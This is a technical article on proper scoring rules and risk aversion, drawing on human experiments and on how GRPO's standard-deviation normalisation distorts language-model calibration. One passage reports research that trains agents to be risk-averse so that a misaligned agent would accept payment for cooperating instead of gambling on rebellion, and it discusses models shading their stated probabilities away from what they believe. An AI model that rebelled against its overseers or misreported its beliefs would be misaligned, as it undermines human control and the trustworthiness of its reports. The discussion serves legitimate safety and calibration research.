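The distortion is smaller when developers apply the function to an average over many answers instead of to each answer. Suppose the objective is −exp(−x/R), where x is the average score on N independent questions. The exponential then splits into a product with one factor per question, and each factor has a risk tolerance of N·R. With 64 questions and b/R = 1, a belief of 0.9 leads to a report of 0.897. Some reinforcement learning methods divide rewards by their spread, which is a different nonlinearity and needs separate treatment.

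### Risk attitudes that models have learned

A model could also have learned risk aversion from human text or earlier training. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 language models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to interpret. One test offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 against various certain amounts. The most common score was that of an expected-value maximizer, and the models often treated the question as an arithmetic problem. With prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, all 29 were risk-averse, and on average they valued a gamble at about a third less than its expected value. Claude Opus 5 recommended a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which has an expected value of $100,000, while Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble.

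The prompt asked the models to advise a user who had received the offer, and a model may think it wise for a person to take the $30,000 even if it is not cautious about its own reward. The lottery scores also did not predict how risky the models' advice was on real dilemmas, such as whether to change careers, although answers to a personality-style survey did. Fish and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a language model answering such questions resembles a person playing for real money or one answering a hypothetical question.

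The formulas for shading also assume that the reporter has a stable utility function. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many standard utility functions to six small models' choices between pairs of lotteries. The best fit predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices, but only 60% of those of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, when guessing would predict about half. The best-fitting curves often didn't have the shape that risk aversion requires. Prompts also changed the results greatly. On a questionnaire about financial risk, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with an aggressive one and 16 with a cautious one. These models are old and small, and Fish and colleagues found that more capable models have more coherent risk preferences, so the formulas may fit current models better.

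Developers can also instil risk aversion on purpose. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did so because a misaligned agent that dislikes risk might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character, gave it as a prompt to a frozen copy of each model, and trained the model to match that copy without being given the prompt. The description specified constant absolute risk aversion with a risk tolerance of $100. Two Gemma models came close to their prompted copies, while two Qwen models improved much less. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about lives saved or a user's money. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble near the point where it should have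 been indifferent.

This safety measure could conflict with honest reporting. If such an agent applied its $100 risk tolerance to payments for forecasts, it would report a belief of 0.9 as 0.88 under a logarithmic score with b = $10, and as 0.75 under one with b = $100.

It is unclear whether anything similar happens during training. Fish, Wang, Dhoot and their colleagues all studied choices about hypothetical money or other goods, and did not score the models' stated probabilities. A model may make cautious choices about money without choosing its reports to affect its training reward. Even if it does choose them that way, reinforcement learning strengthens whichever reports receive more reward on average, so training on a proper score should gradually remove the shading, as long as the model sometimes tries the honest report. Learned risk aversion seems more likely to matter after training,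 when someone offers to pay the model for a forecast.

This distortion would also be hard to recognize, because a report of 0.75 might come from a cautious reporter that believes 0.9 or from a candid one that believes 0.75. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tries to separate the two by measuring how a model's belief about a risk translates into a decision, but this works only if the model states the belief candidly. A more direct test would offer a model a logarithmic payment for its probability and vary b while keeping the question the same. As b grows, the report should move closer to one half if the model has constant absolute risk aversion towards the payment, and should not change if the model is merely underconfident.

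## What experiments with people show, and payment in lottery tickets

Risk-averse people should shade their reported probabilities towards one half, and a stake in the event should shift their reports further. Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in June 2009 in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. They chose the city partly because the exchange rate let them offer sums large enough for risk aversion to matter. The 301 participants were current or former university students, and each answered questions about 30 events.

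### Dice, bonuses and side bets

Every event depended on a roll of two ten-sided dice and had a true probability between 3% and 90%. In ten of the events, the dice gave the two digits of a number from 1 to 100, so "between 1 and 25" had a 25% chance. Another ten depended on the sum of the dice, which made the probability harder to work out. In the last ten, a coin toss decided which of two dice events would count.

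For each event, participants picked one of 149 rows in a table. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it did not. The payments followed the quadratic (Brier) rule, so each row corresponded to a reported probability, although the instructions did not mention probability. One randomly chosen event determined everyone's pay.

There were seven groups of 41 to 48 people. The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. The other six groups differed from it as follows:

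- One group had payments ten times as large, up to slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. Another saw the same large payments but knew they were hypothetical, and received a flat 3,000 francs.
- Two groups received a bonus if the event happened, of 2,000 francs in one group and 8,000 in the other.
- Two groups received 2,000 francs per event that they could keep or bet on the event. A winning bet paid back twice the amount in one group and four times in the other.

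A risk-averse reporter is honest only at the probability where its income is the same whether or not the event happens. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum payment of M, a report of q pays M·(2q − 1) more if the event happens than if it doesn't. Adding a bonus of B for the event therefore moves that probability from 0.5 to 0.5 − B/(2M). The 2,000-franc bonus should move it to 0.25, but the 8,000-franc bonus is too large for the payments to offset, so every report should be too low.

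A side bet has a stranger effect. Suppose each franc bet earns a profit of k francs if the event happens and is lost if it does not. Let W₁ and W₀ be the reporter's total income in the two cases, and u′ its marginal utility. If the reporter bets some of its money but not all of it, it must be indifferent to betting a little more:

p·k·u′(W₁) = (1 − p)·u′(W₀).

The best report also satisfies the condition from the previous section:

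p·(1 − q)·u′(W₁) = (1 − p)·q·u′(W₀).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (1 − q)/k = q, so q = 1/(1 + k), which does not depend on the belief p. When the reporter becomes more confident, it bets more and leaves its report unchanged.

This can happen over a wide range of beliefs. With the sums used in Ouagadougou, a reporter with logarithmic utility and no other wealth should report 0.5 for every belief from 0.5 to 0.7 when a winning bet pays double, and 0.25 for every belief from about 0.18 to 0.46 when it pays fourfold. Outside these ranges, the reporter bets nothing or everything, and its report depends on its belief again.

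### What the participants reported

Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. The table shows the results for the ten simplest events. The crossing point is the probability at which the fitted report equals the true probability. Honest reporters would have a slope of 1 there. The last column gives the fitted report for an event with a true probability of 90%.

| Group | Predicted crossing | Measured crossing | Slope | Report at 90% |
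|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 84% |
| Payments ten times larger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Hypothetical payments | no prediction | 0.50 | 0.90 | 88% |
| Small bonus | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 79% |
| Large bonus | none | 0.39 | 0.52 | 74% |
| Bet pays double | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 78% |
| Bet pays fourfold | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 73% |

Raising the payments caused the largest distortion, which suggests that the participants' relative risk aversion rose as the sums grew. Savage's advice to keep payments small was right for these participants.

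The bonuses lowered the probabilities people reported for likely events, but by less than the theory predicts. The bets also had a weaker effect than predicted. Reported probabilities varied less from likely to unlikely events, but they still varied. On average, people bet some but not all of what they could, whether the event was likely or unlikely.

People offered only hypothetical payments gave the least biased reports, but also the noisiest. Their random error was about a quarter larger than the control group's, and they more often ranked a less likely event above a more likely one. Armantier and Treich conclude that hypothetical payments may be better for a researcher who can tolerate noise more easily than bias.

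Risk aversion does not fully explain these data. In the control group, the slope fell from 0.74 for the simplest events to 0.49 for those based on the sum of the dice, although the probabilities were the same. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treated the harder probabilities as ambiguous and disliked the ambiguity. Some may also have failed to work out the probability and picked a row near the middle.

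Outside the laboratory, a forecaster's stake in the outcome is often much larger than the payment for the forecast, and the questioner usually doesn't know what that stake is. In markets where each forecaster pays the previous one according to a scoring rule, every participant after the first has a stake. Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that no payment scheme can recover the belief of a reporter whose stake is hidden. An experimenter can at least separate the forecast from the bet, for example by choosing at random which one to pay for.

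### Paying in chances of a prize

When the only problem is an unknown attitude to risk, there is an elegant solution, which is to let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. Economists had used lottery payments of this kind in experiments for decades. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned the idea into a general method. For a yes-or-no event it works like this:

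1. The reporter states a probability q.
2. The event happens or doesn't, and the experimenter computes the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if it happened and q² if it didn't.
3. The experimenter draws a random number evenly from 0 to 1.
4. The reporter wins the prize if the squared error is below that number.

The chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the squared error. Averaged over the event, a reporter with belief p wins with probability

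1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²,

which is highest at q = p. The reporter either wins the prize or doesn't, so its expected utility is a constant plus the chance of winning times the extra utility of the prize. The curvature of the utility function makes no difference, because only two points on the curve matter. Anyone who wants the prize should report honestly, whether they are risk-averse, risk-neutral or fond of risk.

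The working paper *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) shows that the result holds even for people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they always prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. The score must have a lower limit, since a chance can't fall below zero. The Brier and spherical scores can be paid this way directly, but the logarithmic score first needs a cap on extreme reports.

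The binarized rule does not solve the problem of stakes. Suppose a reporter has logarithmic utility and a wealth of 1, the prize is 1, and the reporter also receives a bonus of 1 if the event happens. Winning the prize adds 0.69 to its utility if the event doesn't happen but only 0.41 if it does, because the bonus has already made it richer. If the reporter believes the event has a probability of 0.5, its best report is 0.37. The experimenter could restore honesty by paying the bonus in lottery tickets too, but can't do this for stakes outside the experiment, such as a forecaster's share portfolio.

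### Early tests of the binarized rule

In 1999, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found that people's choices were further from risk neutrality when they were paid in lottery tickets than when they were paid in money. Hossain and Okui therefore tested the binarized rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students saw the number of balls of each colour in an urn and stated the probability of drawing a given colour. Each student did this once for pay under the quadratic rule and once under the binarized rule. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 13 percentage points under the quadratic rule and 10 under the binarized rule. More risk-averse students shaded their reports more under the quadratic rule, but not under the binarized rule.

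That analysis left out about a tenth of the answers as missing or abnormal, and every student had read about both rules. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with 120 people in Melbourne. They kept all the data and compared separate groups that had each seen only one rule. Among risk-averse participants, the average error on events whose probability was not 50% was 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule. Among risk-neutral participants, the two rules did not differ significantly, as the theory predicts. The rules did not differ significantly among risk-loving participants either, although the theory predicts less accurate reports from them under the quadratic rule. There were only 17 of them, too few for a firm conclusion.

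The binarized rule clearly did better than the quadratic rule in these experiments, but people's reports were still too close to one half. In Melbourne, the true probabilities were on average 32.5 percentage points away from one half, while the risk-averse participants' reports were 25 points away under the binarized rule and 19 under the quadratic rule.

### When people see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked whether the binarized incentives themselves make people honest. If they do, people who know more about the incentives should report more honestly. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh reported how likely it was that a computer had chosen a red urn rather than a blue one. They had just been told the correct probability, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and any other report counted as false. Every group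 learned that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

The first three columns show the incentives. The last column, added here, gives the overall chance of winning for someone who knows that the probability of red is 80%.

| Report for red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
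| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% for red lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. That looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. Even someone who does the arithmetic correctly finds that the mistake lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents.

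About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment. In the Information version, the screen showed the two chances of winning for any report the participant was considering. The Calculator version added a tool that worked out the overall chance. The No Information version removed all the numbers. In the Feedback version, participants started without numbers, but after each of the ten rounds they learned the chance of winning their reports had given them. The Description version explained the payment method in words. A participant wins if the event happens and the report is above the lower of two random numbers, or if it doesn't happen and the report is below the higher one. This method gives the same chances as the table without showing them.

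The last three columns cover only the rounds in which the true probability was not 50%.

| Version | False reports, all rounds | False reports | Towards 50% | Towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
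| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of the Information group reported the true probability in every round, compared with half of the No Information group. Errors in the Information group averaged 17 percentage points. They were unrelated to participants' attitudes to risk, which is consistent with the binarized rule removing the effect of risk aversion while some other motive remains. One participant explained that "leaving each chance at 75 percent" seemed the best way to earn money.

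Danz and colleagues estimate that, excluding cases with even chances, 38% of the Information group's false reports came from the task itself, since a similar share appeared when people were given no numbers. They attribute about 25% to difficulty combining the two chances, because the calculator removed that share, and the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives. One possible explanation for that 37% is that people like being protected whichever urn comes up.

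The Feedback results fit this account less well. False reports increased as people learned about the incentives, but most of those in the last two rounds leaned towards the nearer extreme. Learning the incentives made people less accurate in both versions, but reports shifted clearly towards one half only in the Information version.

Another test involved no forecasting. Danz and colleagues showed 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets like those in the payment table, told them that the red ticket would count with a chance of 20% or 30%, and asked them only to choose a pair. When the chance was 20%, half of them chose a pair closer to equal chances than the best one, and another fifth chose one that was too extreme, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the chance was 30%, at most 43% did. This is a demanding test, because nobody had told the participants which choice was best and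 a near miss barely lowered their chance of winning. Still, it shows that the incentives alone do not lead most people to the honest choice.

The quadratic rule had the same defect. In an online version paid in money, false reports rose from 25.6% to 39.2% when people saw the incentives. The bias can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, using the binarized rule to ask people how likely they were to win a tournament. When the payment numbers were hidden, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women who had performed equally well. The gap was 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, when people could see the numbers.

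Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original Pittsburgh data and confirmed that reports were biased towards one half. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but the reanalysis adds no data from new participants.

### Simply asking

If incentives can make reports worse, it may be better to ask for a probability and pay a flat fee. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares flat fees with the binarized rule and with a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. In that method, the experimenter randomly draws a chance of winning. If it is higher than the probability the participant reported, the participant plays a lottery with that chance of winning the prize. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize if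 the event happens.

Both incentive schemes took longer and felt harder than simple questions, and neither made reports more accurate on average. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research network that published the study, errors were systematically larger under the binarized rule than with simple questions. People who were good with numbers did better than others under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, but not under the binarized rule.

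Some evidence does favour incentives. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which incentivised reports were better than unpaid ones, and in Ouagadougou real payments reduced the noise. Incentives may help more when a question takes effort than when the answer is already on the screen, as it was in Pittsburgh. But the Pittsburgh participants also had the more effortful task of updating their probabilities after seeing balls drawn from the urn. There, when the correct answer was well away from 50%, people who saw the incentives still answered exactly 50% about four times as often as people who did not see them.

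*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. Their 2022 paper suggests asking only for the information needed. A researcher who only needs to know whether a belief is above 30% can ask exactly that, and can then attach a much larger penalty to the wrong answer. The Description version is another reasonable choice, since it kept false reports low without hiding the payment method.

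### What carries over to trained models

Lottery payment does not improve the incentives of an agent trained to maximise its average reward. The binarized rule makes a person's expected utility linear in the score, and the agent's objective already is. If the Brier score is shifted to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.64 and a 64% chance of a reward of 1 contribute equally to the average.

The lottery would add noise to a learning signal that is already weak. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8. Reporting 0.8 then earns only 0.01 more on average than reporting 0.7. If the two reports are scored on separate questions, each report needs about 3,300 questions before the difference is twice its standard error, or about 11,000 with lottery payment. Scoring both reports against the same outcome, without the lottery, cuts the number to about 260.

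People and models may therefore both be insensitive to flat incentives, but for different reasons. A person can look at the payment table and decide to give up a penny or two for protection against the unlikely outcome. When a model is trained, random variation in its rewards can hide small differences in expected score between reports. Scaling up the scores does not help, because it scales up the noise by the same factor. Using more samples helps, as does scoring several reports on the same question.

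Lottery payment could still be useful if a developer suspects that the training process applies an unknown function to each reward. A lottery has only two possible rewards, and any increasing function keeps the higher one higher, so the best report is still the one most likely to earn it. This protection does not cover methods that adjust a reward according to the other answers sampled with it.

The results on bonuses and bets apply only to models that are risk-averse about the reward they receive, such as the agents that Dhoot and colleagues trained to be cautious about money. An agent trained to maximize average reward has no reason to hedge. A language model might still have learned to hedge from human text, and do so when a prompt describes the payments. A simple test, based on the Pittsburgh design, is to tell the model a probability and ask it to report that probability, with and without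 the payment table.

The findings apply most directly to the people who supply training data. Suppose developers ask annotators how confident they are in each judgement and show them what every possible answer would pay. A simple model that Danz and colleagues fitted to their data implies that people would report about 71% on average when the true probability is 80%. A reward model fitted to such reports would learn 71% under any strictly proper rule, because the labels are already distorted.

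## What reinforcement learning does to a proper score

A language model may not learn to report honestly even with accurate labels and a strictly proper rule, because the training method can change the score before using it. The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Its standard version includes a division step that turns every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event into an incentive to report 0 or 1. Developers can fix this by leaving out that step.

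### From a score to an update

For a forecasting question, GRPO works like this:

1. The model answers the same question n times. Each time it reasons afresh and states a probability.
2. The scoring rule scores every report against the outcome, which is the same for the whole group.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. The standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.
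5. The result is the sample's *advantage*. The update makes the tokens of samples with positive advantages more likely and those of samples with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and four samples report 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows their advantages under the Brier rule. The averages weight the two outcomes by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3.

| Report | Subtraction only: event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average | With division: event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
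|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −1.50 | 1.28 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.26 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 1.14 | −1.40 | 0.38 |

With subtraction only, the honest report has the highest average advantage. Adding the division gives a report of 0.9 the highest average advantage and makes the honest report's slightly negative.

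### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

The model draws its samples independently, so subtracting the other reports' scores lowers the expected advantage of every possible report by the same amount. The group mean also includes the report's own score, so subtracting the mean removes 1/n of that score. The expected advantage is therefore (n − 1)/n times the difference between the report's expected score and the model's average score. With four samples, the expected update is three quarters of its full size, but its direction is unchanged.

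Bereket and Leskovec proved this for yes-or-no events in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), and Ye and colleagues extended the proof to any number of outcomes. The RLOO method leaves each sample's own score out of the mean, which removes even the factor of (n − 1)/n.

Economists use a similar scheme for people. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) pay each forecaster relative to the average payment of all the others. Honest reporting remains optimal because no forecaster's report affects what the others receive.

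### Why dividing by the standard deviation is not

A proper rule keeps a forecaster from exaggerating by balancing frequent small gains against rare large losses. In the table, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 gains 0.08 when the event happens and loses 0.32 when it doesn't. But the scores are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their spread shrinks the large loss much more than the small gain.

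This happens under every strictly proper rule. Under a rule with curvature G″, raising the report q changes the score at the rate (1 − q)·G″(q) if the event happens and −q·G″(q) if it doesn't. Suppose all the reports lie close to their average, m. If the event happens, a report's score differs from the group's average by about (1 − m)·G″(m) times the report's distance from m. The standard deviation of the scores is the same factor times the spread of the reports. The factor cancels, leaving

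z = (report − m) / (spread of the reports).

If the event doesn't happen, the same steps give −z. The average advantage is therefore

p·z − (1 − p)·z = (2p − 1)·z.

This formula no longer depends on the scoring rule or on how the reports compare with p. If p is above one half, training favours the higher reports in the group, whether those reports are above or below p. Without the division, the average advantage is about (p − m)·G″(m)·(report − m), which changes sign when the average report, m, passes the true probability, p.

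Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two samples, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, however far apart the reports are. The higher report gets a positive advantage if the event happens and a negative one if it doesn't.

Ye and colleagues describe the distortion as a change of target. In large groups, the division trains the model towards probabilities in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of the scores when that outcome happens. For closely spaced reports on a yes-or-no event, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model already reports about 0.7, its target is 0.84. Once it reports 0.84, its target becomes 0.93, and the target keeps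 rising towards 1.

The distortion is much weaker early in training if the model's reports are distributed evenly over the whole range, because the two spreads are then equal. Bereket and Leskovec found that the advantages are nearly correct in that case and become biased as the reports concentrate.

With more than two outcomes, the result can be overconfidence, but it can also be a wrong ranking of the outcomes. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the spreads of the scores are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, the target becomes about 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. If the ratio is 3 : 2 : 1, the target is 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39, which gives the least likely outcome the highest probability.

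The bias arises because the divisor depends on the outcome. If developers knew the true frequency and scored each report by its expected score, the division would only rescale the update for that question. Dividing by the standard deviation across a large batch of questions should also avoid most of the problem, since a single outcome barely affects that standard deviation.

### Training with and without the division

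Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on an artificial task with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A table stood in for the language model, and it learned how often to choose each of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the logarithmic score. Standard GRPO learned to report 0.01 for every category with a true probability below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, close to the 0.24 that this behaviour should produce. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the error was 0.002.

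They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing one gene in a gene-editing experiment would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in the cell.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial task | Calibration error, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
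| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

PPO, an older method, predicts each sample's reward with a separately trained model instead of using a group average. All four methods were about equally accurate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Bereket and Leskovec also found that clipping, a common technique that limits how far one batch of samples can change the model, didn't harm calibration, even with a very tight limit.

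Their experiments used only the logarithmic score, but Ye and colleagues tested the Brier score too. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that searches a news archive before forecasting, with 16 samples per group. The test questions mostly had several possible outcomes. These are the many-outcome Brier losses after 39 training steps, where lower is better:

| Reward | With division | Without division |
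|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score, with a floor | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model's loss was 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. Under the Brier reward, part of the gap in loss between the two trained models came from unusable answers, which count as the worst possible loss of 2. The model trained with division gave 121 unusable answers in 3,188 forecasts, and the model trained without it gave 3. Excluding these answers would shrink the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. Under the logarithmic reward, unusable answers were rare in both runs, so nearly the whole gap came from worse probabilities. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, and the models trained with division were overconfident.

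Training their main model on the Brier score, without the division, lowered its loss from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave both the trained and the untrained model the articles that each had found. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. Replacing the untrained model's articles with the trained model's lowered the loss of whichever model read them by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training had improved the search for evidence, but most of the gain came from turning the evidence into better probabilities.

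### Payment by rank

Forecasting tournaments often create the same incentive to exaggerate by giving prizes to the top few forecasters. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both beating a rival and their own proper score. They found that these forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe.

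For example, suppose 21 forecasters compete for one prize on eight independent questions, and all of them believe that each event has a probability of 0.8. If everyone reports 0.8, they tie, and each has a 4.8% chance of winning the prize in a draw. If one forecaster reports 1 on every question, that forecaster wins outright when all eight events happen, a 16.8% chance. The exaggeration more than triples the chance of winning, although it raises the expected Brier loss from 1.28 to 1.6.

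Competitors also benefit from predicting one another. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest after modelling "the competitors' submissions" as well as each team's chance of winning each game.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. Forecasters would then try to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of coming first. But if beating the crowd earns too many extra tickets, the original problem returns. The lottery also can't remove the prestige of a high rank, and forecasters who enter many contests can choose which results to publicise.

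Replacing scores with ranks within a GRPO group would be at least as harmful as the division. Under any strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event, the highest report scores best if the event happens and worst if it doesn't, so the ranks depend only on the outcome and the order of the reports. Whenever p is above one half, higher reports get better ranks on average.

### When a score depends on the other samples

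Even subtracting the mean can do harm if a sample's reward depends on the other samples in its group. A plain proper score for a stated probability doesn't depend on them, but some methods treat how often the model gives an answer as its forecast probability for that answer. For example, if the model answers A in 70% of its samples, its forecast for A is 0.7.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, applies this idea to the ordinary reward of 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, whose average is the improper linear score. If q(a) is the share of samples that give answer a, Fan splits this average into two parts:

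q(right answer) = ½·[2·q(right answer) − Σ q(a)²] + ½·Σ q(a)².

The bracket is the many-outcome Brier score plus 1. The last term is half the chance that two samples agree. This term makes the ordinary reward improper, because it rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. Suppose 70% of a set of problems have the answer A and 30% have B, and the model can't tell the problems apart. The ordinary reward is highest if the model always answers A, while the Brier part is highest if it answers A 70% of the time.

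Developers can train on the Brier part alone by subtracting from each sample's reward the fraction of the other samples that gave the same answer. But if GRPO then subtracts the group mean, it restores 1/(n − 1) of the term that rewards agreement, where n is the number of samples in the group. That is one seventh of the term with eight samples and all of it with two. Fan gives a corrected version for groups of three or more.

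Gao and colleagues explain why this happens. A sample that repeats another's answer lowers both samples' rewards. Subtracting the mean reward then gives the repeating sample credit for lowering the other's reward. Their remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each sample with its effect on the whole group's reward, and works with as few as two samples.

They tested this by training a model to answer opinion-survey questions with the same frequencies as people, using a reward equivalent to a Brier score. With two samples per question, GRPO gave the majority answer almost every time, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Training with Team-GRPO instead lowered it from 0.20 to 0.08. Neither method divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so subtracting the mean was enough to cause GRPO's failure.

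### Five proper rules under the same training

If the reward is a plain proper score and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the expected updates favour honest reports under every strictly proper rule. The choice of rule could still matter, because training is short and each update rests on a few noisy samples. Turtel and colleagues tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with five rules.

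The questions were about news events and had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a ceasefire would be signed by a given date. The model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date, but could not search for more. There were 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, and the answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions. Each version trained for 200 steps with eight samples per question, and only the reward differed between versions. Turtel and colleagues kept the logarithmic score finite by limiting reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, so honest reporting remained optimal.

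The table averages five forecasts per test question. The Brier losses are for the yes-or-no version. Discrimination is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't.

| Training reward | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average output, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
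| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Always reporting 28.5% would give a Brier loss of 0.204. All five rules improved on the untrained model, and the differences among the best four were small. With one forecast per question instead of five, the order changed, and Beta(2, 8) and the spherical rule did very slightly better than the Brier rule.

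Most of these results come from a single training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times each, the Brier rule's small lead disappeared, with an average Brier loss of 0.1651 after logarithmic training and 0.1662 after Brier training. The logarithmic rule kept its lead in calibration, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. Average discrimination was identical.

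Beta(8, 8) did worst, probably because it puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half. When it and the Brier rule are scaled to the same total weight, it gives errors at probabilities near 0.1 about 1/400 as much weight as the Brier rule does. Most events in this study were unlikely, so the model had little incentive to report their probabilities accurately.

Turtel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that divides each improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to report too high or too low on average. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the variation that doesn't. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier loss, and a negative figure means the trained model got worse in that respect.

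| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The models trained with the logarithmic and Brier rules had almost the same loss but made different kinds of error in all three runs. Brier training gave more informative but noisier forecasts than logarithmic training. A developer who can average several forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier rule, because averaging reduces noise. In the runs shown in the table, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's loss to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's to 0.1627.

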